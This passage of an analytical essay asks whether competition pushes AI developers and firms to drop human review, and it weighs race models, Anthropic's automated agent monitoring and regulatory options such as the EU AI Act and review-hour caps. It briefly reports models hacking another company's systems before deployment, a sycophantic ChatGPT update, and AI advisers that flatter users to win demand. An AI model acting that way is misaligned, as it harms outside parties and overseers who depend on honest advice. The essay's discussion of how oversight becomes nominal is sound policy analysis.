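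Review may not weaken the firm's position much if it only delays each improvement. Suppose each round lowers the cost of processing an invoice by 1%, and the firm and its rival both complete one round a week. If review makes the firm adopt each improvement a day later, its costs are on average about 0.14% higher than the rival's, and the gap never widens. If review instead holds the firm to one round a week while the rival completes two, then after a year the firm's costs have fallen by 41% and the rival's by 65%, and the gap is still growing.

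Even a gap of that size may not lose the firm many customers. The firm started at 2.7 cents per invoice, so it now spends 1.6 cents and the rival spends 0.95 cents. If customers pay 50 cents per invoice, the rival can undercut the firm by little more than 1%. Many customers would pay that much extra to avoid having difficult invoices sent back to them.

Speed matters far more in high-frequency trading. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern imagines a trading program in which a human overseer accounts for half the time each decision takes. However fast the software becomes, the firm can at most double its speed while the overseer stays. Gwern therefore thinks profitable trading firms can't keep many people in the process. This makes failures like the one at Knight Capital unsurprising to Gwern, because staff may not find a fault before the losses mount.

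Frontier AI development may resemble trading more than invoice processing. The research group METR studied how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's research work probably explains most of the increase. A developer that stayed at the old pace would make about half as much progress each year. METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further, so the gap could keep growing.

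### A race with one winner

A delay matters most when only the first to finish gains anything. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race between *n* teams that each want to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ. Each team also chooses a level of precautions *s*, from 0 for none to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and its project then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

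Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who wins when *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1. Human review fits the model as a precaution because it takes time and lowers the risk.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team reduces its precautions by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e* on average, so the team gains ε*se*/µ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it now faces an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/*n*. No team wants to change its precautions when the gain equals the cost:

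se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

If µ is at least as large as *en*, every team takes full precautions. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*).

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table applies their formulas with µ set to 1, so dropping all precautions helps a team as much as moving from the lowest possible capability to the highest.

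| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In this model, the chance of disaster rises with the number of teams, the enmity between them and, more surprisingly, how much they know about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut precautions. If all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader sets its level of precautions, *s*, to its lead over the second team divided by the level of enmity, *e*, and takes full precautions if the lead is at least *e*. A developer that is comfortably ahead can therefore keep its human reviewers.

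The model supports a weaker claim than the five-step argument. Competition lowers precautions by an amount that depends on the race, and it removes them completely only when capability hardly matters. For example, two competing teams with an enmity of 0.5 and no information still take every precaution. The model also assumes a single prize, but the invoice firm sells its service every month and can share the market with a slightly cheaper rival.

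Developers can change some of these conditions. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* now reports how well the company's successive models predict text, a measure of progress in the first stage of training. OpenAI accepts that this tells competitors more about its progress, but considers shared safety measures more urgent. Developers who already know their own capability can't forget it, so the relevant comparison is between the table's last two columns, where openness either makes no difference or lowers the risk. At full enmity, however, openness raises the risk once capability matters more than it does in the table.

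### When the person becomes the weak part

Gwern's trading example is part of a wider argument against "tool AIs", systems that only give advice and leave people to approve and carry out every action. Gwern expects "agent AIs", which act for themselves, to replace them, because users want a task done and advice is only a substitute for that. Agents should also learn better, because a system that can act can choose which data to study, which experiment to run next and how long to think about a hard case.

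His example of advanced chess, in which people play with computer help, is close to a selection loop. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, the program suggested moves and people won by choosing well among them. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as clicking on the wrong move. People now mostly prepare the program's openings before the game.

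Gwern also offers a short proof that an agent can match any tool, because it can always decline to act, though he adds that it must first learn when to decline. Similarly, a reviewer helps only if they know when to overrule the program. Gwern's reasoning seems to favour keeping a reviewer, who can always accept the program's top candidate and so need never do worse, apart from the delay. But the chess players had that option too, and still lost games by making mistakes.

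Some evidence suggests that AI is catching up on less clearly defined choices. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment that tested Claude's judgment about what a researcher should do next at a difficult point in a real project. Claude matched the researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, which is fast improvement, but it still differed in more than a third of cases.

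Everyone agrees on what counts as winning in chess, but not in invoice processing. At the invoice firm, a program that chooses by invoices per dollar will beat any careful reviewer on that measure, even as it returns a growing number of difficult invoices. Automated choice can therefore match or beat human choice on what a market measures while doing worse for the people in it. How long this can last depends on how soon customers notice and whether they can leave.

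Gwern accepts that laws, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, though he thinks the pressure to adopt them will always exist. Human review can also become a formality before anyone removes it. He points to the US Air Force, which has struggled to hire enough pilots to oversee its drones, and sees signs that the workload is leading pilots to approve decisions without properly reviewing them.

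### Copying the leader

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that evolution will shape AI even though people design it. Natural selection requires that individuals vary, that later ones resemble earlier ones, and that some variants spread faster than others. A selection loop meets all three conditions by design, because its candidates differ, each round starts from the last winner, and candidates survive based on their scores.

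The same conditions can apply to firms and how they make decisions. Hendrycks expects people to check AI output carefully at first, then drop the checks for efficiency after months or years without needing to correct anything. He also expects companies with weaker systems to copy stronger ones, and those that resist to lose out to competitors.

How quickly competition removes human reviewers depends on how much faster firms grow without them. Suppose firms that keep a reviewer have half the market, and firms without one grow 5% faster each year. The firms with reviewers still have 38% of the market after ten years and 8% after fifty. If the others grow 50% faster, the firms with reviewers have less than 2% after ten years. If skipping review occasionally ruins a firm, the firms that keep it could do better on average.

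One of Hendrycks's examples is Microsoft's browser Internet Explorer, which lost its users to rivals such as Google's Chrome. Microsoft copied the leader, as the argument predicts, and now offers a browser that uses the same underlying technology as Chrome. But Internet Explorer lost partly because it had a reputation for poor security, so competition favoured safety where users could notice it.

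Leading AI developers evidently expect their rivals to copy them. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to withhold information that could speed up other developers. A rival can copy a method it learns about, but it can't easily tell whether a competitor's reviewers read what they approve. Firms may therefore copy the leaders' products sooner than their review practices.

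The hundreds of ordinary software companies that Chen and Stratton studied compete with one another, and they put more labour into review after adopting AI agents. This evidence does not fit a general retreat from human review so far, but a few years may be too short to show whether firms that review less outcompete the others.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect firms that keep strict human oversight to be at a significant disadvantage, and perhaps to become uncompetitive. They also describe how this pressure could reinforce itself. If people expect AI to take over a task, they have less reason to learn it, and firms have less reason to train them. The invoice firm might stop teaching anyone to process invoices by hand. Its next reviewer would then know less, and automated choice would look better partly because human review had become worse.

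Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments can easily relieve this pressure. Companies that profit from automation can use the money to influence laws and public opinion. Limiting AI usually means giving up some economic value, and the more value is lost, the stronger the incentive to evade the limits. Countries that accept such limits may also fall behind those that don't. Kulveit and colleagues therefore call these limits mostly stopgaps, though possibly important ones.

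The argument that competition forces developers to remove human choice relies on incentives, which can change. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. A serious failure could interrupt that progress. Even Amazon's comparatively small outages led it to bring back double review for its critical systems.

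### Drexler's reply

Drexler accepts that developers will be under pressure to go faster, but he does not think people have to lose control as a result. For basic AI research, he argues that the results need not affect the outside world directly, and that human involvement can delay the loop only when people take part in the loop itself.

People who guide research can check, for instance, how well a new component works in applications, and their assessments help determine which lines of research get more resources. People who monitor research track how information flows, how resources are used and what finished components can do. Neither job requires anyone to approve each round, so Drexler thinks a developer can keep both and still run research at full speed.

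He expects AI to take over tactical decisions in areas such as missile guidance and financial trading, where a slow decision can lose the contest. Strategic decisions, he says, have higher stakes and are less urgent, and people may disagree about what counts as a good result. An AI system that can make an excellent strategic decision can also suggest several excellent options for a person to choose among.

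People can choose a strategy slowly and still respond quickly, because the strategy can specify in advance what to do in an emergency. American planners have revised their nuclear strategy over decades, yet it provides for immediate counterstrikes. Drexler adds that as people hand over higher-level decisions to AI systems, the risks grow and the benefits shrink. He therefore expects senior decision makers to keep their authority unless someone forces them out.

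He also argues that human involvement has benefits as well as drawbacks. In design work, finding out what people want is part of the task, so a service that skips it delivers a worse design. At the invoice firm, a reviewer who asks customers which invoices they mind getting back improves the product.

### What the reply leaves open

Drexler's argument about research does not protect the invoice firm's reviewer, because it leaves out applications such as the invoice pipeline. It also depends on research staying separate from the outside world. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. If models can do that before deployment, a developer may need people closer to the research loop than Drexler assumed.

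A person who guides the loop from outside no longer chooses among candidates, and the chess players who prepare openings are now in this position. Suppose a research loop completes 12 rounds a day and picks one of 10,000 candidates in each round, while a person picks one of eight research directions each month. In 30 days the program supplies about 4,800 bits of selection, and the person supplies at most three. Those three bits may still matter more than all the rest, just as the officials who wrote Cigna's list mattered more than the doctors who signed the denials. But the person's choice does not limit how many rounds take place, and the person never sees most of the winning candidates.

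In his account of strategic decisions, Drexler writes that a decision maker under time pressure could look over a menu of "presumably excellent options" and make "a quick, gut choice." Such a choice can still express what the person wants if the options really differ, but it will not catch an option that only looks excellent, because checking takes time. Whoever prepared the menu has therefore done all the checking and most of the selecting.

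The menu may not be neutral either. Drexler warns that if developers compete to supply AI advice and measure success by demand, they will often produce advice that appeals more than it helps, much as false news can attract more attention than true news. Suppose two companies sell the invoice firm a program that prepares its weekly shortlist. One program explains the weaknesses of all eight candidates, which makes choosing slow and uncomfortable. The other praises one candidate as the obvious choice, so reviewers finish in ten minutes and rate the program highly. The second program may win the market. If it does, every firm will still have a human reviewer, but competition will have made the review nominal.

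### Research led by Claude

Recent figures from Anthropic show people leaving much of the detailed work of AI research to AI. The company estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, "leads" means the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. AI either led or worked closely with people on more than 90% of the work. In every area Anthropic measured, people were still involved at some point between finding a problem and deploying the solution.

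About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. A program screens every action before the agent carries it out. In August it made more than a billion decisions and blocked about one action in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. Another system reads the records afterwards and flags about 100,000 of them a week for further automated checks. From these, the programs select about 50 a week for a person to review, which is few enough to read carefully.

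This is much closer to Drexler's guidance and monitoring than to humans choosing among candidates. It supports the claim that a leading developer will give up human participation when AI can do the work. It does not show that competition forced Anthropic to do so, since a company with no rivals would also want cheaper and faster research. It also does not show that a developer must remove people altogether to keep up, because Anthropic reached its current speed with people still supervising.

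The estimate also has limits. Anthropic derived it from internal messages and other work records, using a prototype index. "Supervises" could mean anything from reading every result to glancing at a summary, and Anthropic has not said how often supervisors reject what Claude proposes.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic writes that it would expect its numbers to shift if developers coordinated on the pace of frontier AI. It does not say which numbers would shift or by how much, but the remark suggests that the current numbers partly reflect a lack of coordination among rivals.

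### Releases and training held back

Developers have also accepted delays that their rivals did not have to, which shows that they do not always give way to competition. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed the release of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, to do more safety tests. In early September 2026, it disclosed the pause in training that followed the Hugging Face hack.

These decisions contrast with OpenAI's 2025 launch of a sycophantic ChatGPT update despite some testers' unease. But the decisions are weaker evidence than they look. OpenAI released the postponed model on 5 August 2025, after a short delay. Launching a badly behaved model could also have driven customers away, so holding it back may have been good business. And outsiders are more likely to hear about releases that a company stopped than about those it should have stopped.

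They were also decisions about whole models, which senior people make a few times a year. Thousands of smaller choices have already shaped a model by the time anyone decides whether to release it. A company can keep a firm human veto over launches while AI makes nearly all of those smaller choices.

Company leaders disagree about whether companies can hold back on their own. Ghaffary reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for government regulation and a wider slowdown, while OpenAI's Sam Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that companies would pace AI safely themselves. President Trump rejected new rules. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has also said that the world should have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. No company would need to ask for this if each could wait as long as it liked without being put at a disadvantage.

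### Routine, consequential and strategic choices

The five steps hold better for some decisions than for others. At the invoice firm, choosing which of two similar models reads clean pages might be routine. Connecting the pipeline to a bank is consequential. Deciding what the service is for, and which harms to customers the firm will not accept, is strategic. For a frontier developer, deciding whether to release a model is also strategic.

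| Step in the argument | Routine choices | Consequential choices | Strategic choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human choice slows selection | Yes, because there are so many | Yes, if the loop has to wait | Barely, because there are so few |
| The delay affects the developer's position | Often, once the delays add up | In a close race, but less in a market with room for several firms | Rarely, though a delayed launch can be costly |
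| Automated choice does as well on what others measure | Yes, or soon | For common faults, but rare or late harm may not show up | No agreed measure exists |
| Those who fall behind copy or lose influence | Yes | Partly, since failures can also ruin the firms that skip review | Slowly |
| Nothing imposes the same delay on everyone | Yes | Mostly, apart from some regulated uses | Mostly |

The argument that competition forces developers to remove human choice is close to correct for routine decisions. A person adds little to a choice between two similar models, and a firm that requires human review of every such choice will be at a disadvantage. Automating these decisions does little harm if the firm limits what they can change and periodically checks their cumulative effect.

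People can keep strategic choices, as Drexler says, because a week is a negligible delay for a decision that lasts a year. The danger is that they stop exercising judgment while formally remaining in charge, as when a board takes five minutes to pick from options its AI adviser has made attractive. Competition does not require boards to decide this way, but it rewards advisers that encourage it.

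Consequential choices are the ones that competition could take away from people and whose loss would do real harm. The invoice firm can probably take two hours to review a bank connection, since its customers would hardly notice the delay and a mistake could cost $500,000. A frontier developer with a rival close behind has much less room to delay. It may believe that a day's review is worth the delay and still skip it, because it expects the rival to skip it too. If both had to take a day for review, neither would fall behind the other by doing so.

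## Rules that would bind every competitor

Suppose two rival firms earn $10 million a year each if both have people review their consequential changes. If only one skips review, it earns $12 million and the other earns $6 million. If both skip it, accidents leave them with $8 million each. Either firm gains $2 million by skipping review, whatever its rival does, so both skip it and each earns $2 million less than if both had kept it.

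A penalty that applies to both firms could change this. If inspectors catch every firm that skips review, any fine above $2 million is enough. If they catch only one in four, the fine has to exceed $8 million. In general, a rule deters cheating if

q × F > G

where *q* is the chance of getting caught, *F* is the penalty and *G* is the gain from cheating. *G* rises as searches get faster, because a firm that skips review then gains more rounds. *q* depends largely on what inspectors have to check.

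| Rule | Who checks | What cheating looks like | Which limit it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to have human review | A regulator or auditor who reads the records | Signing without reading | Rate, weakly; direction and errors only if the review is effective |
| Cap on the pace of change | A regulator or gatekeeper who counts releases or review hours | Packing more into each release, or running extra rounds between releases | Rate, and errors if reviewers use the time |
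| Liability for unreviewed changes | Courts, after someone sues | Hiding which change did the harm, or signing to avoid blame | Errors that victims notice |
| Agreement between developers or states | The other parties, or an inspector they all accept | A second selection loop that nobody declares | Whichever limit the parties can verify, usually rate |

### A duty to have a reviewer

The best-known rule of this kind is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers high-risk systems such as those that rank job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system.

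The article sets no minimum time per decision and no maximum number of decisions per reviewer. It requires a second person only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border control.

Article 14 also governs how a system is used, not how its configuration is chosen. A recruiter must be able to overrule a ranking of applicants, but a program may have selected the ranking system from 10,000 candidate systems. The Act does require a new assessment after a substantial modification, but that assessment examines the modified system and does not require that a person picked it from several alternatives.

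None of this applies yet. Article 14 was due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for uses such as employment and education. The EU has postponed it to December 2027 for those uses and to August 2028 for regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates are fixed, so companies can't count on another postponement if the standards are late again. A selection loop with two-hour rounds could complete more than 5,800 rounds during the 16-month delay.

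A rule that only requires human review tends to produce nominal review, because firms can still compete by reviewing less thoroughly. In the earlier example, a careful review cost the invoice firm $2,200, nearly all of it for waiting. Signing without reading takes seconds and leaves the same record. At 15 changes a week, a firm that reads what it approves pays about $1.7 million a year more than a rival that only signs. An inspector who looks for signatures will find that both firms comply, just as Cigna could show a doctor's signature on every denial.

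Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents and found three approaches. Some policies restrict decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Any human involvement, however slight, exempts a decision from such a rule, so an agency has a reason to add a reviewer who merely rubber-stamps decisions. Other policies rely on officials to override the algorithm when they disagree with it. The strictest policies require "meaningful" oversight, but none defines it.

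Green mainly objects that people are bad at knowing when to override an algorithm. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often depart from defendants' risk scores, frequently to detain people whose scores favored release, and they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Some studies found that explaining an algorithm's output made people trust wrong recommendations more.

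Some of the guidance documents treat a reviewer who nearly always agrees with the algorithm as no reviewer. This test may not catch nominal review, because a reviewer with a quota of overrides could meet it by overriding decisions at random.

Green also argues that these policies make it easier to adopt a faulty algorithm, because a person is supposedly checking it, and that they shift the blame from the managers who bought it to the clerk who used it. One of his examples is a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that let judges consult a commercial risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld one man's sentence because, it said, the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that a score is useless unless it influences sentences, in which case it has to be accurate whether or not a judge is involved.

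Much of his evidence comes from officials who decide about one person at a time, which resembles answering permission prompts more than choosing a configuration once a week. He also cites an evaluation in which staff did override many of a child-welfare tool's errors. The evidence shows that lawmakers can't assume oversight works, but not that it always fails.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and get public approval before using it. A similar rule could require a firm that runs a selection loop to prove that its reviewers catch planted faults. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible checks, from simple checklists to expensive experiments that test whether oversight works. A regulator with little money will prefer the checklist, which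 a firm can pass even if its review is nominal.

Tests of the reviewers would also reflect their working conditions, which Article 14 largely neglects. The article requires providers to enable reviewers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this focus on providers does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. For example, a warning from the provider will not help a reviewer whose employer allows 30 seconds per decision.

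### Capping the pace

Inspectors can count releases far more easily than they can tell whether somebody read them. If the law allowed each pipeline only one release a week, a day's review would no longer put a firm behind its rivals, because every firm would have to wait.

Between weekly releases, a firm could still run 84 two-hour rounds of selection, each starting from the last winner, and put only the final winner into service. The cap would limit how often customers get a new version, but not how much selection went into it. To limit the selection itself, the rule would have to cover every new starting point, and these are much harder for an outsider to count than releases. Firms could also bundle more changes into each release, so the rule would have to limit the size of a release too.

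Naito proposes capping reviewers' hours. An institution might fix its examiners' review time at 100 hours a week, with unfinished items waiting until the next week. No item counts as complete until someone has reviewed it to the required depth, so a longer queue does not shorten the reviews. If the invoice firm capped its reviewer at 32 hours a week and its search sent 64 two-hour decisions, the reviewer would complete 16 that week and the other 48 would wait.

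The cap keeps reviewers from being overloaded, but the queue can still grow without end. With a cap of *K* hours and a demand of *W* hours, an institution can admit at most a share *K*/*W* of the demand over the long run without the queue growing, so doubling demand halves that share. Naito prefers a growing queue to the usual alternative, in which the institution seems to keep up while the reviews get worse without anyone noticing, because people can see a queue and argue about who should go first.

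Naito would decide who goes first by limiting how many items each verified person can submit and scoring each item by the work it is likely to cause. The score uses only features that a program can count, because an AI system that judged content could make mistakes or be fooled, and a human judge would use up the time that the cap protects. For a patent application, the program divides the number of pages, claims and references by the usual number for each, ignores any ratio below one, and multiplies the rest. An application with twice the usual number of each scores 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

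High-scoring items need an additional step that takes up the applicant's time. In Naito's illustration, the applicant waits at an office for two hours multiplied by the ratio of the score to a threshold, so an item scoring eight times the threshold requires a 16-hour wait. Companies could pay people to wait, but 1,000 applications would still require 1,000 waits. Naito doesn't recommend this version because it would be hardest on disabled people and those who live far from an office. It shows only that a design can meet his requirements.

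Naito simulated the scheme 100,000 times, drawing the growth rates and other unknowns at random. In the median run, the limit and the score kept an institution within capacity until year eight, while hiring and training alone did so until year five. The table shows how often each approach lasted longer under different assumptions. The remaining runs were ties.

| Assumption | Limit and score last longer | Hiring alone lasts longer |
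|---|---|---|
| Main assumptions | 91.2% | 1.8% |
| The score halves the load at first, but its effect fades to nothing in five years | 19.9% | 31.4% |
| No score, only a limit on submissions | 16.1% | 54.9% |
| No limit on submissions, only a score | 76.0% | 6.5% |
| Submissions grow by no more than 5% a year | 48.6% | 33.4% |

The scheme loses its advantage in most runs if the effect of the score fades within about six years. Naito thinks applicants might learn to beat the score in one or two years, because a language model can easily rewrite a document to fit any set of counts. Applicants did something similar without AI after the European Patent Office introduced higher fees for long lists of claims in 2008, filing fewer claims while keeping their protection just as broad.

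The limit on submissions looks poor in the table because Naito assumes that running the scheme takes money from hiring. If it takes none, the limit never does worse than hiring alone. And if the time per item stays constant, the limit keeps the load within capacity for all 30 years of the simulation. He therefore regards the limit and the cap on hours as the durable parts, and would drop the score once it stopped working.

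No institution has tried the design, so the three-year figure comes from ranges that Naito chose. Even when the scheme works, half of the demand exceeds capacity by year ten in the median run, compared with 82% under hiring alone.

The invoice firm controls its own search, so it could cap its reviewer's hours and hold back every change the reviewer had no time to check. It might not dare to do this unless its rivals had to do the same. A regulator who imposed such a cap would need to know how long reviews really take, because a firm could record two hours for a review that lasted five minutes. A firm could also label most of its changes routine so that they never reached the reviewer.

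### Two papers a month

arXiv, the website where researchers post papers before peer review, has had a cap of this sort since 1 October 2026. Each person may submit two new papers per calendar month. Volunteer moderators check each paper for basic scholarly standards. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September, up from 20,569 in the same month two years earlier, and that they generated almost 9,000 support requests. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out what is reasonable for authors who use AI.

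According to The Insider, rejected papers count towards the limit because they take up moderators' time too. A submitter therefore can't send twenty poor papers and hope two get through. The Insider quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, as saying that a fairly small share of authors send many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. If he is right, the limit could save a lot of work without affecting most researchers.

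A joint paper counts only against the person who uploads it. The astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around the limit by taking turns, and ten co-authors could upload 20 papers a month between them. The limit also does not cap total submissions. If 20,182 people each submitted two papers, they would match September's record. Authors can also put more into each paper, and moderators would then need longer to check it.

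It is too early to tell whether the limit will reduce the moderators' work, but it is easy to enforce. Every paper must be submitted through arXiv's website, so a program can count submissions and refuse the third. Researchers compete for credit, but the limit applies to all of them, so nobody who obeys it falls behind the others on the site. AI developers run search programs on their own computers, where there is no comparable checkpoint.

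### Paying for harm

Liability makes a firm count losses that it would otherwise ignore. It needs no gate or inspector, because the people harmed bring the case. In the earlier example, the firm skipped a $2,200 review because it bore only $100,000 of a $500,000 loss. If it had to compensate others for the remaining $400,000, the review would save it $2,500 on average, so it would keep its reviewer.

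This works only if victims recover most of their losses. With these numbers, reviewing pays only if the firm expects to bear at least $440,000 of the $500,000 loss, which means compensating outsiders for at least 85% of what they lose. Customers may never trace their losses to a configuration change, and the firm may not be able to either if it kept poor records and has built 600 more rounds on that change.

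A small firm also can't lose more than it owns. If the invoice firm has $200,000, a review saves it at most $1,000 on average, so it will skip the review however much a court might award. Compulsory insurance could help, because an insurer would want to check the firm's reviewers before agreeing to cover their mistakes. At a frontier developer, the worst outcomes might cause more damage than any company or insurer could pay for.

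A law that made firms liable only for changes that nobody reviewed would give them a strong reason to sign off on changes without reading them. In the example, outsiders lose an average of $4,000 per change, and a signature would free the firm from paying any of it. Holding the firm liable whether or not somebody had signed would be better. The firm would then gain from review only when it prevented harm, and could still skip it for trivial changes. The liability should also fall on the company and not on an overworked reviewer, to whom Green's objection about blame would fully apply.

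### Agreeing to wait

Developers could agree that no configuration will start a new round until someone has spent a day reviewing it. If they all kept the agreement, none would fall behind the others by waiting. But a company could break it by running a second loop without this review on other computers, and outsiders would only see its products improving a little faster than expected. Rivals that suspected this would have a reason to do the same.

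An agreement also has to include every serious competitor. If three of four leading developers wait and the fourth doesn't, the three fall behind. Rivals that agree to slow down their products may also be breaking competition law, and they might need a government's permission. Reid and colleagues describe a similar problem for AI agents that work across company boundaries, where neither single organisations nor voluntary coalitions can close some of the gaps in coordination.

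States could make the rule compulsory at home, but they would then face the same problem with each other. Arms agreements have held partly because they limited things that states could count. The 1972 SALT I agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile launchers, which each side could photograph from satellites. Removing a human reviewer is a configuration change, which satellites can't detect. A limit on large data centres would be easier to verify and would slow searches down, but it would not require a person to choose anything.

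### What US measures require

None of the four main US measures in force or pending requires a person to choose among configurations. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 and could include a rule about human approval.

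California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also requires published frameworks, sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in a US state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

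These laws could still support human choice indirectly. SB 53 requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes, so a company that promised human approval of every new permission would have to keep that promise. In Illinois, an auditor could check whether it had. But each company writes its own framework, and one worried about rivals has good reason to keep its promises vague. Incident reports come after the harm, so they can help people correct errors but do not limit the rate or direction of selection.

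### Two pilots and a drug regulator

Rules that require human workers can survive competition for decades, even when they are expensive to follow. US airlines must have at least two pilots on every airliner, although the autopilot does most of the flying and an airline that needed only one pilot could charge less than the others. In the 1950s, a long-distance crew often also included a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. Better equipment replaced them one after another, and in 1981 a presidential task force concluded that new jets could fly safely without the engineer.

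Regulators therefore do let a machine take over a job once they accept that it can do it. They have not yet accepted this for the second pilot. A 2025 study for the European Union's aviation safety agency found too little evidence that, with current cockpits, leaving one pilot at the controls during cruise would be as safe as having two.

Several conditions help preserve the rule requiring a second pilot. Crashes are public, and investigators publish the causes. Airlines and aircraft makers are few enough to license and inspect individually. Compliance is easy to check because anyone can count the people in a cockpit. Pilots' unions also defend the rule, whereas few reviewers of AI configurations have a union.

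Checking that the required number of people are present does not show that they are paying attention. In October 2009, a Northwest Airlines flight to Minneapolis had two pilots, as the rule required, but both were busy with their laptops and flew about 150 miles past the city. For over an hour, they supervised the autopilot in name only. Their failure was noticed the same evening because the plane had not landed, but when a reviewer misses a bad configuration, there may be no such sign.

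Drug approval has lasted even longer. In 1937, a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans, and the next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. An application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected, much as an AI judge's pick might go into use unless a human reviewer objects by a deadline.

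In 1960, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already sold in Europe. She found the safety data inadequate and kept asking for more, and each request kept the drug from being approved automatically. Late in 1961, doctors linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected thousands of babies in other countries. In 1962, Congress abolished automatic approval. Since then, companies have needed the FDA's explicit approval for a new drug and have also had to prove that it works.

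The FDA has kept up with its work partly because drug makers have paid fees since 1992, which fund many of its reviewers. Its capacity can therefore rise with the number of applications, whereas Naito assumes that capacity grows by a fixed amount each year. The FDA also makes few decisions. It approves about 50 entirely new drugs a year, and a standard review takes around ten months. Approval limits errors and slows the release of drugs, but companies still decide which drugs to develop.

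### Changes inside a company

Frontier AI development meets the condition that there be few firms fairly well, since a handful of companies train the most capable models. A regulator could know each of them as well as the FDA knows a large drug maker. But thousands of businesses run pipelines like the invoice firm's, and no regulator could know them all that closely.

Only some failures are visible. People noticed when Amazon's shop could not take payments and when ChatGPT began to flatter its users. But when a pipeline gradually returns more invoices, there is no obvious event like a crash. In a developer's research loop, the effects of a bad choice may first appear several models later, when nobody can trace them back to one decision.

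Compliance is the hardest condition to meet. Outsiders can see that a company has released a new model, but they can't see the rounds of selection that came before it. The company keeps the records and decides what counts as a change. Unlike a drug, which stays the same after approval, a pipeline may have a new configuration every week, so a regulator who approved each one could have to make 52 decisions a year for a single product.

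Some internal events are easier to check than others because ordinary software can record them, including every new permission, change to the score and release to customers. A law could require companies to keep these records in a form they can't alter later, and to name the person who approved each entry. Auditors could then compare the records with what the system does, and test the reviewers by planting faults. Such a law would cover many of the consequential choices at the invoice firm, including the bank connection, but it would miss the prompt edit that turned "and" into "or" unless it also covered prompts in components that make payments.

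An inspector would probably have to work inside the company to check rounds that never leave a developer's computers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already stations inspectors permanently at nuclear power plants, where they can walk into the control room. Placing a few people at each leading AI developer would cost little compared with what those companies spend on computing. The inspectors would still need to sample the rounds, because a loop with two-hour rounds finishes 12 a day.
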